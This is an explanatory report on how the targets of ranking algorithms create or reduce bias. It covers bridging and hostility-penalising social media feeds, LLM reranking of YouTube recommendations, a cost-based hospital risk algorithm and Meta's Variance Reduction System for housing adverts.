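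The bridging rule may partly explain this result. Burton and colleagues ranked by evenness, which would put post C first in the earlier example. A rule that also required many upvotes might have selected more persuasive arguments. Each topic also had only 12 arguments, and everyone in the bridging condition read the same three, so the result depends heavily on those three.

These percentages could also easily be due to chance. Each ranking had only about 200 readers, so the groups of 100 overlap heavily. By a rough calculation, an average over three topics would typically fall about 17 points from 50% even if all five rankings had identical effects. Bridging led the personalised feed by 15 points.

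The other three topics were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Readers of the intelligence-based feed became more accurate than readers of the random feed in 80% of comparisons, the bridging feed in 59%, and the non-personalised engagement feed in only 25%. Two of the three predicted events did not happen, so arguments that simply made people more doubtful would have scored well on this test.

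People who saw the personalised feed rated its posts as more insightful than readers of any other feed rated theirs, and upvoted them more. Yet their opinions converged less and were less accurate than under any other ranking. The difference in ratings is statistically solid, but the differences in accuracy and agreement, like the bridging result, could be due to chance. If those differences are real, choosing a feed by asking users whether its posts were insightful would lead a platform towards the one that leaves them with the least accurate opinions.

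### What people conclude about everyone else

People also use their feeds to judge what others think and post. Brady and colleagues studied this in four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated network (*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*). They focused on political posts that side with the reader's own group and use moral and emotional language.

Engagement rankings showed participants disproportionately many of these posts. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post them, and this misperception helped explain why they intended to post more of them. A bridging ranking reduced the number of these posts but led participants to underestimate how common some of them were.

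Suppose that 20% of a network's posts are of this kind, but they make up 35% of an engagement feed and 8% of a bridging feed. Both feeds are biased relative to the whole network. A reader who takes the feed as a fair sample will overestimate the share of these posts by 15 percentage points with the engagement feed and underestimate it by 12 with the bridging feed.

The two errors may not be equally harmful. If overestimating leads people to post more of this content, underestimating may lead them to post less, which would gradually make their impression more accurate. But bridging also removes some posts that are more than empty outrage. A true report of discrimination would rank low if one party's supporters dismissed it, and readers would then underestimate how many people are concerned about it.

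### Five rankings on three platforms

A platform that wants to rank a new post by cross-party approval cannot wait for 72 ratings. It has to predict who will approve, and one of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did this. Stray and colleagues chose three of the rankings through a competition judged by experts and added two of their own, which Google Jigsaw partly funded. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied them to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 participants, including a control group. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 9,709 because they include people who had not completed the first survey.)

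- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if classifiers from Google Jigsaw found qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning in them.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and fearmongering.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with posts that contradict ideas about the parties. One of the examples it gave its language model was news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
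- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model expected both parties to like.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

Only *Diverse Approval* was bridging in the sense used so far. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower rating became its score. The ranking reserved at least 15% of posts for political or social issues so that politics wouldn't disappear. The first two rankings rewarded writing that seemed likely to bridge divides, without estimating whether both sides would approve. A moving personal story about one party's grievances could score highly on them and still annoy the other party.

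The table shows effects on affective polarisation and on users' reported experience, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level. The experience index is based on questions such as whether people had made a meaningful connection or seen something bad for the world in the past two weeks. A negative effect on the index means a worse experience.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation | Reported experience |
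|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Together, the rankings reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The average gap was about 40 degrees. This measure is part of the polarisation index, which also covers how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On its own, the reduction narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. People appeared to grow warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, but neither change is significant alone.

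The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, knowledge of the news, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports it. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 0.062 SD. *Add News* was designed to improve knowledge of the news but did not.

For *Diverse Approval*, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in polarisation of 0.046 SD to a rise of 0.024 SD, so the ranking could be as effective as the best of the others or have no benefit. The team did not systematically check the language model's ratings against the views of real Republicans and Democrats, so a weak result might reflect inaccurate ratings. *Diverse Approval* also reached Facebook only eight days before the pre-election survey began, but *Add News* started at the same time and had the largest effect.

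The experiment has not yet shown whether the feeds became less one-sided. The team collected 196 million posts and comments but had not analysed their text when it announced its first results, which cover only the rankings' effects on people.

### Minutes gained and lost

The rankings changed how long people spent on each platform. The table shows the change in minutes per day on a computer, and the asterisks mean the same as before. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit.

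| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The last row seems to describe only the first two rankings. The supplement gives almost identical figures for those two alone, while a simple average of all five would be −0.29 on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The statistical model is a likely cause. It compares people on the same date who are equally far into the experiment, and most of the control group's start dates were set to match the first two rankings, which began in September. The other three began in October, so the control group may have had almost nobody to compare with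 their users. The analysis of polarisation uses a different method and does not have this problem.

Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can reduce polarisation without necessarily losing engagement. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* fits this conclusion, since it raised time on X by about 16% and barely changed total time across the three platforms. The conclusion fits *Diverse Approval* less well, because that ranking cut time on X by about 17%. The extension could not record phone use, so some of these changes may come from people switching between devices.

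### Is an effect this small worth having?

A fall of 0.027 SD would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. The data are compatible with a fall of 0.003 to 0.051 SD. A strict correction for the experiment's ten primary outcomes would require a p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect) below 0.005. The decline in users' experience, with a p-value of about 0.002, would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarisation, at about 0.02, would not. The evidence that users' experience worsened is therefore stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell.

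The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* nevertheless argues that the effect matters. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of that rise. Other ways of reducing polarisation, such as showing people a video, achieve 5.4 degrees on average, but their effect wears off, whereas a platform can leave a ranking on indefinitely. The paper also gives three reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone: it would cover phones as well as computers, people who became less polarised would share less polarising material, and people would have a reason to write more constructive posts.

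The first reason is sound, but the second depends on how strongly people influence one another. If each person passes on half of any change to the people around them, and they do the same in turn, the total effect doubles to 0.054 SD. To reach ten times the measured effect, people would have to pass on 90% of every change.

The third reason could have the largest effect, good or bad. Authors do respond to rankings, as the Polish party did when it became more negative after Facebook's 2018 overhaul. With this ranking, they might add a line of compassion to an attack, since the classifiers score only the text. Real approval from both parties is harder to fake, though an organised group could pose as supporters of the other side.

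Stray and colleagues also suggest that six months was long enough for users to adjust, so the measured effect is probably the lasting one. If so, the effect on each person would not keep growing, and any further gain would have to come from other users and authors.

The worse experience might limit adoption. It came mainly from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. The team suggests that these posts may have displaced ones people valued, or that more news about the other side is unpleasant. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that an algorithm that could improve discussion has little value if users leave the platform.

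Some users are now choosing such a ranking themselves. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky, a Bluesky feed that builds on the Challenge, by the end of August 2026. Users set a slider to balance predicted engagement against a score for constructive writing. Like the first two rankings in the experiment, this score is based on the text of a post, but MySky's developers hope eventually to take into account who responds well to a post and which community they belong to. That would make it possible to test bridging on real approval from both sides, which Stray and colleagues used a language model to predict.

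## Does demoting hostile posts or the loudest accounts reduce the bias?

Ranking by cross-party approval lowers hostile posts indirectly, because one side is unlikely to approve of them. A platform can also lower them directly, by subtracting penalties from its usual score:

score(i) = E(i) − λ · h(i) − γ · a(i)

Here E(i) is the weighted sum of predicted actions on post i. h(i) is 1 if the post is hostile, a(i) is 1 if its author has posted a lot that day, and each is 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the penalty for hostile content, and γ sets the penalty for influence. In the example at the start of this report, with a reply weight of 20, the insult scored 0.83 and the tax guide 0.45. Any λ above 0.38 would put the tax guide first.

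### Scoring posts for hostility

Chenyan Jia and colleagues proposed a penalty of the first kind in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023). They used a language model to score posts for anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity. Piccardi and colleagues, a team that includes Jia, report that the model's scores matched those of trained annotators about as closely as the annotators' scores matched one another. They also report that using the model to change a fixed feed reduced polarisation in the lab. The team then tested the method on people's own X feeds in a 2025 study in *Science*.

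Their system first picks out political posts, defined broadly to include social issues and current events. A language model then checks each one for eight attitudes:

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- social distance, such as not wanting the other side as friends
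- biased evaluation of politicised facts

A post gets one point for each attitude it expresses, and counts as hostile if it has at least four points. The score measures how many kinds of hostility a post contains, not how strong they are. A crude one-line insult to a party might get only one point and not be demoted, while a calmly worded post could get four by expressing contempt for the party's supporters and arguing that nobody should trust them, befriend them or work with them.

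A browser extension moved every hostile post further down the feed for some participants, who could still reach it by scrolling. This amounts to making λ larger than any difference in predicted engagement. For others, the extension inserted a hostile post that matched the reader's own politics about once every 30 posts.

### Ten days on X

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. Their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. About a third of the posts they saw were political, and a third of those were hostile, so hostile political posts made up 10.6% of the feed. The extension then changed the feeds for seven days. The table shows the effects relative to control groups, on scales from 0 to 100. All the effects are statistically significant.

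| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Feelings of calm and excitement did not change. The final survey found no significant effect on emotions, so the changes in anger and sadness probably faded quickly.

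Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth with about three years of growing polarisation in the United States. Their final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study did not measure how long the change lasts. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation slightly over a much longer period.

The two changes altered warmth by similar amounts, although exposure fell by 91% in one group and rose by only 23% in the other. If warmth changed in proportion to exposure, the second group would have cooled by about 0.5 degrees rather than the estimated 2.5. A proportional effect is still possible, because the data are compatible with a drop of 0.2 to 4.8 degrees in that group.

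The study found no significant effect on engagement, but it was too small to rule out a loss. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. If these differences are real, the like rate fell by 16% and the reshare rate by 38%. Participants had also agreed to use X daily, so their number of visits is weak evidence of whether they would have stayed by choice.

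In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore lose little engagement by replacing hostile political posts with civil ones.

In Milli and colleagues' Twitter data, cutting hostile posts by roughly 30% would have undone the increase from engagement ranking. The 91% cut leaves a feed biased against hostile posts relative to what the followed accounts wrote. The case for a cut that large has to be that hostile posts do harm, and the effects on warmth and anger are evidence for that. A platform that only wanted to undo its own amplification could choose a smaller λ.

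### Turning down frequent posters on Bluesky

The second penalty targets overrepresentation. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) explains that amplifying a few provocative accounts makes them seem more typical of the network than they are. Brady's experiment around the 2024 election gave each of 2,000 Bluesky users an engagement feed, a chronological feed or a new one called "diversified extremity".

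The supplement to Brady's paper describes how the new ranking works. It starts with the posts that got the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, and selects those most similar to posts the user has engaged with before. It ranks non-political posts by predicted engagement alone, but adjusts the scores of political posts in three ways:

- A post loses points if Perspective API, a set of classifiers from Google Jigsaw, rates it as likely to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.
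- It gains points if the same service rates it as likely to be constructive.
- It loses points if its author is a "superposter", someone who has posted more than five times in 24 hours. About 1% of accounts do so, and the count restarts each day.

In a pilot, the team adjusted mildly for content by multiplying the logarithm of a post's likes by a factor between 0.965, for a purely toxic post, and 1.02, for a purely constructive one. A constructive post needed about 690 likes to score the same as a toxic post with 1,000.

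Two of the three adjustments described in the supplement are based on content, which contradicts Brady's statement to Kellogg Insight that the team was not "making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". The experiment tested these two together with the third, so its results can't show which kind of penalty mattered.

Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media* reports that moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. Kellogg Insight gives a post-election increase of 57.3% for political posts, so the figure of nearly 80% probably describes outrage. Posts from accounts that users did not follow were more likely to be toxic. At the peak, 15.8% of them were, compared with 10.0% of posts from accounts that users followed.

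The new ranking showed less political, toxic and moralising content than the engagement feed. It still showed more divisive content than the network as a whole, whereas the chronological feed matched the network closely. Brady originally called the new feed "representative", but changed the name after referees objected. One pointed out that a team aiming for representative feeds could pick posts at random.

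### What Bluesky users believed about one another

Users of the engagement feed overestimated how much the two parties disliked each other. According to a referee's summary of Brady's results, people with the chronological feed perceived less animosity and felt less of it themselves. Their views on six issues, including abortion and gun control, were no less extreme.

Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic political posts on Bluesky by about 33 percentage points. People with the engagement feed saw more toxic posts but overestimated their share by only about 29 points. Estimates of the share of political posts overall followed a similar pattern, and both differences disappeared after the election. Northwestern IPR says that the engagement feed reduced users' ability to gauge social norms, but on these two measures it made them slightly more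 accurate. Brady had found the opposite in earlier experiments on a simulated network.

The engagement feed also made toxic posts seem less acceptable. Participants rated how appropriate other people on Bluesky would consider such posts, on a scale from −50 to 50, and Brady compared these guesses with the average of participants' own opinions. Before the election, people with the chronological feed guessed about 2 points too high, people with the engagement feed guessed about 3 points too low, and users of the new feed were almost exactly right. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often start fights, and that people who see the fights conclude that others disapprove. If so, the more accurate belief may be less useful, because people who think toxic posts are unwelcome have a reason not to write them.

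None of this visibly changed what people engaged with, but participants rarely engaged with divisive posts. For most types of content, the study could rule out only falls larger than 50% to 70% and rises larger than 100% to 175%, so engagement with such posts could have doubled undetected.

Participants said they enjoyed Bluesky more with the new feed than with the engagement feed. Weekly logins did not differ, but the study required people to log in twice a day, so the ratings are better evidence than the logins that a platform could adopt this ranking without driving users away.

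### Who decides what counts as hostile?

Using a model to detect some of the eight attitudes requires taking a political side. For example, detecting support for an undemocratic candidate requires deciding which candidates are undemocratic. Opposing cooperation with the other party is also an ordinary political position, as when people urge their party not to compromise on abortion. But leaving this attitude out of the definition might weaken the effect. In an exploratory analysis by Piccardi and colleagues, it was one of three attitudes whose share of the feed predicted colder feelings, along with partisan animosity and biased evaluation of facts.

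The same team calls its approach bipartisan because the effects on readers did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The model could still demote one party's authors more readily than the other's for equally hostile posts.

Changing the definition now takes only a few lines of text. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), three language models reordered real YouTube recommendations according to written instructions. One prompt contained only the instruction to match the user's recent viewing. The other added instructions to make topics and viewpoints more varied and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political videos. The table gives the probability that such a video ranked above a randomly chosen video of another kind, for users with right-leaning viewing histories. The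 probability was 0.48 in YouTube's own order.

| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match recent viewing | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Match, broaden and demote | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The second prompt lost most of the first one's gain in relevance, but its rankings still matched users' viewing at least as well as YouTube's order did. That is an easy standard to meet, because YouTube doesn't rank by similarity to past videos. The study also had no live users, so it can't show how people would respond.

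Ghasemian and colleagues call prompt design "a value-laden choice rather than a neutral default", and the results depended on the model as well as the prompt's wording. When the prompt said only to match recent viewing, two of the three models promoted extreme videos to people who had watched them before. When another prompt asked for partisan content, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests. A platform that writes its target as a prompt therefore also adopts some of the model developer's choices.

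Even with an agreed definition, models make many mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini labelled videos as conspiratorial or extreme for this study, human reviewers disagreed with 38% of its positive labels. The task is hard for people too, as the two human annotators had an agreement score of only 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Brady's study, the first classifier for posts about social groups was right 62% of the time, and the team had to replace it.

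Errors like these become a bias if they affect some groups more than others. One of Brady's examples of a post classified as toxic uses capitals and swear words to celebrate a better interface for the graphics program Blender. The classifier seems to have reacted to the swearing. The new ranking wouldn't have demoted this post, because it isn't political, but it might have demoted an equally cheerful one about an election.

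Suppose two groups each write 1,000 political posts, 100 of them hostile, and a classifier catches 88 of the hostile posts in each group. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the first group's harmless posts and 6% of the second's, it will demote 115 posts from the first group and 142 from the second. The error rates might differ because the second group swears more or writes in a dialect that the classifier handles badly. As in comparisons between feeds, overall accuracy would not show this gap.

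Penalties can also demote posts that express justified anger. About 10% of the posts that Brady's team classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage. These posts typically made a reasoned argument and added a sentence of condemnation, as in a call to investigate whether Florida officials had misused emergency resources to relocate migrants. The engagement feed promoted them along with other outrage. This partly explains why the new feed, whose formula rewarded constructive content, still contained slightly less of it than the engagement feed.

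The penalty on superposters is the other part of the explanation. In both feeds, superposters wrote more toxic posts than other people did, but also more constructive ones, so demoting them removed some of the most reasoned commentary.

Demoting accounts only for how often they post would avoid some of these problems. It requires no definition of hostility, so it can't mistake a dialect or an angry argument for hostility. But it would demote a journalist who posts six updates on election night and not someone who posts five insults every day. Someone who writes 40 posts a day could avoid the penalty by spreading them over eight accounts. The penalty also doesn't depend on how many people an account reaches, so a celebrity who posts once a day to millions would keep all of their influence.

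It is also unknown whether such a penalty would make feeds less hostile on its own, because Brady's ranking combined it with two judgements of content. A trial on Bluesky could separate their effects by comparing four feeds: one with neither the penalty nor the content judgements, one with only the penalty, one with only the content judgements, and one with both.

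## Does the target also decide who gets health care and who sees job adverts?

Social networks don't record what a post is worth to its reader, so any alternative to engagement is another proxy. Hospitals, however, do record how ill their patients are, and in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used such records to trace a medical algorithm's racial bias to its target. They then tested other targets.

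### Equal cost, unequal illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicts a patient's total medical costs for the next year from the current year's insurance claims. It uses diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol the rest of the top 45%.

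Cost is a sensible proxy for need because sicker people usually get more care, but it doesn't count care that people need and don't get. Black patients at this hospital cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, so the paper suggests other barriers, such as transport, jobs, childcare, distrust of doctors and prejudice among doctors.

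Suppose that treating a chronic illness costs $5,000 a year for a white patient but $4,000 for a Black patient, because the Black patient gets fewer appointments. A predicted cost of $20,000 then means four illnesses for the white patient and five for the Black patient. The actual gap was similar. At the cutoff for automatic selection, white patients had an average of 3.8 chronic illnesses and Black patients had 4.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

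Obermeyer and colleagues call the algorithm unbiased if

E[illness | score, Black] = E[illness | score, white]

which means that Black and white patients with the same score are equally ill on average. The algorithm fails this test, but it roughly passes the same test with cost in place of illness. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. A hospital that checked the predictions only against costs would have found little wrong.

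The team estimated how many places the bias affected by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably raise it less, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance.

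### What a new target changed

The team then trained three algorithms on the hospital's data, using the same inputs and method but different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. Black patients made up about 12% of the whole sample.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
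|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for less of the following year's spending, which matters to a hospital that wants to save money. But according to the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite, these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce overall costs. Cost was therefore a doubtful target even without the racial gap.

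Doctors' judgement did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference the paper reports as not significant. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%.

The algorithm's developer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted illness and predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

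The inputs and training process stayed the same, so this is unusually clear evidence that a new target can reduce a bias. It may still overstate the improvement, because the team measured the bias using chronic illnesses, which were also part of the new target. Blood pressure and blood tests, which the paper used to confirm the original bias, would be a more independent check. A target built from diagnoses would also miss some of the need that cost missed, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

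The 84% comes from a test on existing data. Obermeyer and colleagues said they were working with the developer, unpaid, on better targets for a future version, but this doesn't show that more Black patients got places. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* later returned to the case to examine how the choice of inputs affects who is selected. An input can improve a forecast of cost by revealing that a patient has poor access to care, which lowers the patient's score for the wrong reason. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend first drawing a causal model, which is a diagram of what influences what. In this case it would show that access to care affects cost separately from health.

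### How an advert finds its audience

Software also decides who sees an advert for a job or a flat. On Facebook and Instagram, adverts compete in an auction each time there is a chance to show one to a user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to rank them:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

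The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the advert. It plays the same role as the predicted likes and replies in a feed. Advertisers generally set a budget, and Meta bids for each user on their behalf.

An advertiser can therefore choose an audience that is half men and half women and still reach mostly men. In this invented example, an advertiser bids $1 per click for a job advert with a quality score of 0.01. The advert appears if its total value is higher than any rival's.

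| Cause of the skew | User | Predicted click rate | Job advert's total value | Best rival's total value | Does the job advert appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Man | 2% | 0.030 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Predictions | Woman | 1% | 0.020 | 0.025 | No |
| Prices | Man | 2% | 0.030 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Prices | Woman | 2% | 0.030 | 0.035 | No |

In the first two rows, the woman misses the advert because the system predicts that she will be less interested. In the last two, it predicts the same interest from both users, but other advertisers are willing to pay more to reach her.

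Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found both causes on Facebook. They compared pairs of adverts to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's. Even with highly inclusive targeting, an advert's content and its budget each significantly affected who saw it. Content matters because it affects the predictions. Budget probably matters because an advertiser with little money can win only the cheapest views.

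Predictions learned from past clicks can be biased here for the same reasons as in a feed. The skew can also extend beyond adverts for jobs and housing. A lawsuit filed in Washington, D.C., in February 2025 alleges that Meta steered for-profit college adverts towards Black users and public college adverts towards white users (Clearinghouse, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*).

### When women cost more to reach

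In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) field-tested an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally. Fewer women than men saw it because of advertising prices, not because of how often women clicked. The Lazaridis Institute's summary explains that many advertisers particularly want to reach women aged 25 to 34, so showing them any advert costs more. An algorithm that selects the cheapest views will therefore show the advert mostly to men. Lambrecht and Tucker report the same pattern on other major digital platforms.

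A better proxy for users' interest wouldn't remove this skew. Suppose 1,000 views cost $5 among men and $10 among women, and both are equally likely to want the job. With $100, an advertiser can buy 20,000 views by men alone, or about 6,700 views by each group. If the target is the number of interested people reached per dollar, showing the advert only to men is better, even if the platform knows exactly who is interested. Splitting the views equally reduces the total by a third, and a target that counts only the total gives the platform no reason to do so.

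### A constraint on housing adverts

The US government sued Meta over its housing adverts in June 2022. Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the suit as the first federal case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once, paying a penalty of $115,054 and agreeing to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

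A 2019 settlement had already restricted how advertisers could target housing adverts. Imana and colleagues cite an audit that found demographic bias in two of Meta's audience-building tools despite those measures. The new system instead compares who sees an advert with who could have seen it.

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. VRS compares each group's share of views in that audience with its share of views of the housing advert:

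variance = ½ Σ₉ |e₉ − d₉|

The sum runs over the groups g. For each group, e_g is its share of all advert views in the eligible audience, and d_g is its share of views of this advert. This "variance" is unrelated to the statistical kind. If men and women each have 50% of the eligible views, but men get 40% of the advert's views and women 60%, the variance is 0.10, meaning that a tenth of the advert's views would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

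The Justice Department announced the final targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing adverts by sex and for 81.0% by estimated race. Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

VRS leaves the auction's target in place and adds a limit on how uneven the result may be. It periodically measures the variance and then changes the advertiser's bid by a multiplier m:

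total value = m × bid × estimated action rate + quality score

A model trained on past data determines whether to raise or lower m for each user, without that user's race or sex as an input. The method can correct either kind of skew. In the example above, any m over 1.5 would show the advert to the woman with the lower predicted click rate, and any m over 1.25 to the woman whom rivals pay more to reach. But an m below 0.75 for men would also close the gap, by hiding the advert from everyone.

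### What outside tests found

Meta's own paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports significant improvements in simulations and live tests. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta pays and the Justice Department approved, verified that the system met its targets, but it worked from summary figures that Meta supplied and ran no adverts of its own.

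Imana and colleagues ran each advert once with the housing label, which switched VRS on, and once without it. Meta may reject housing adverts that lack the label, so the team used adverts for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities. Each ran for a day on a budget of $20, to an audience drawn from North Carolina voter records with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The two versions went to separate audiences so that they would not compete with each other.

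Of the experiment's 36 pairs, 18 tested race and 18 tested sex. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with VRS it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so VRS had less to correct.

These results probably make VRS look somewhat better than it was. Outsiders can't see the eligible audience's real shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the results of the adverts that ran with VRS. If VRS had consistently missed its goal in one direction, the estimate would have shifted in the same direction. Still, the adverts with VRS reached similar mixes of people despite their very different content, which suggests that the system was working.

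Adverts with VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. For the hair product, both groups lost reach in four of six pairs, as in the example where the advert disappears for men. Advertisers don't see these effects because Meta does not report how VRS changes their bids.

Meta later extended the system voluntarily to job and credit adverts, for which no court order required it to meet a target. The results were much weaker. Black users accounted for 43% to 44% of the hair advert's views with the housing label, 55% to 60% with the job or credit label, and 60% to 65% with no label. These figures come from one advert and three audiences, so they are limited evidence about job adverts in general.

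The settlement's wording leaves further gaps. It counts views rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance. It also counts every advert equally, however many views it gets. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of views, so a company could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta did this.

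They also tested a simpler method, which splits the budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women and runs a separate campaign for each. In most comparisons, it reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money, so VRS cost more than it had to. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal views, however, because one group may cost more to reach. The settlement also bars housing advertisers from targeting by race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budgets itself.

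Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the settlement took effect. The Clearinghouse docket listed no extension as of November 2025. Unless oversight was extended, Meta has been free since that date to weaken or drop VRS, although it is still subject to the Fair Housing Act. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* calls 2025 "The Year of Institutional Adoption and Deregulation" for AI in housing.

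### When the records hold no better measure

The medical algorithm was easier to correct than the job advert algorithm because the hospital's records already contained a better measure of need. Doctors had recorded patients' diagnoses whether or not the algorithm selected them. With job adverts, there is no record of whether a woman who never saw an advert would have applied.

Hires and signed leases would be closer to the advertiser's real goal than clicks, but they usually happen outside the platform. They also depend on decisions by employers and landlords, which can be biased, like the performance reviews in the earlier example. No measure of interest would remove a skew caused by prices.

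A regulator can then require a particular outcome, but someone has to choose the standard. The settlement gives more weight to people who use Meta's platforms heavily. If men in an evenly split audience see twice as many adverts as women, they get two thirds of the eligible views, so an advert for a flat that is shown to two men for every woman would have a variance of zero. The standard also accepts whatever audience the advertiser chooses, so a landlord's advert targeted at a mostly white area can meet it fully while reaching few Black users.

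A constraint like this also reduces useful skews along with harmful ones. In the experiment, VRS showed the hair advert to fewer Black women, who were probably the people most interested in it, so it would be a poor rule for advertising in general. For housing, the law treats equal access as more important than predicted interest, and click data can't show which should matter more.

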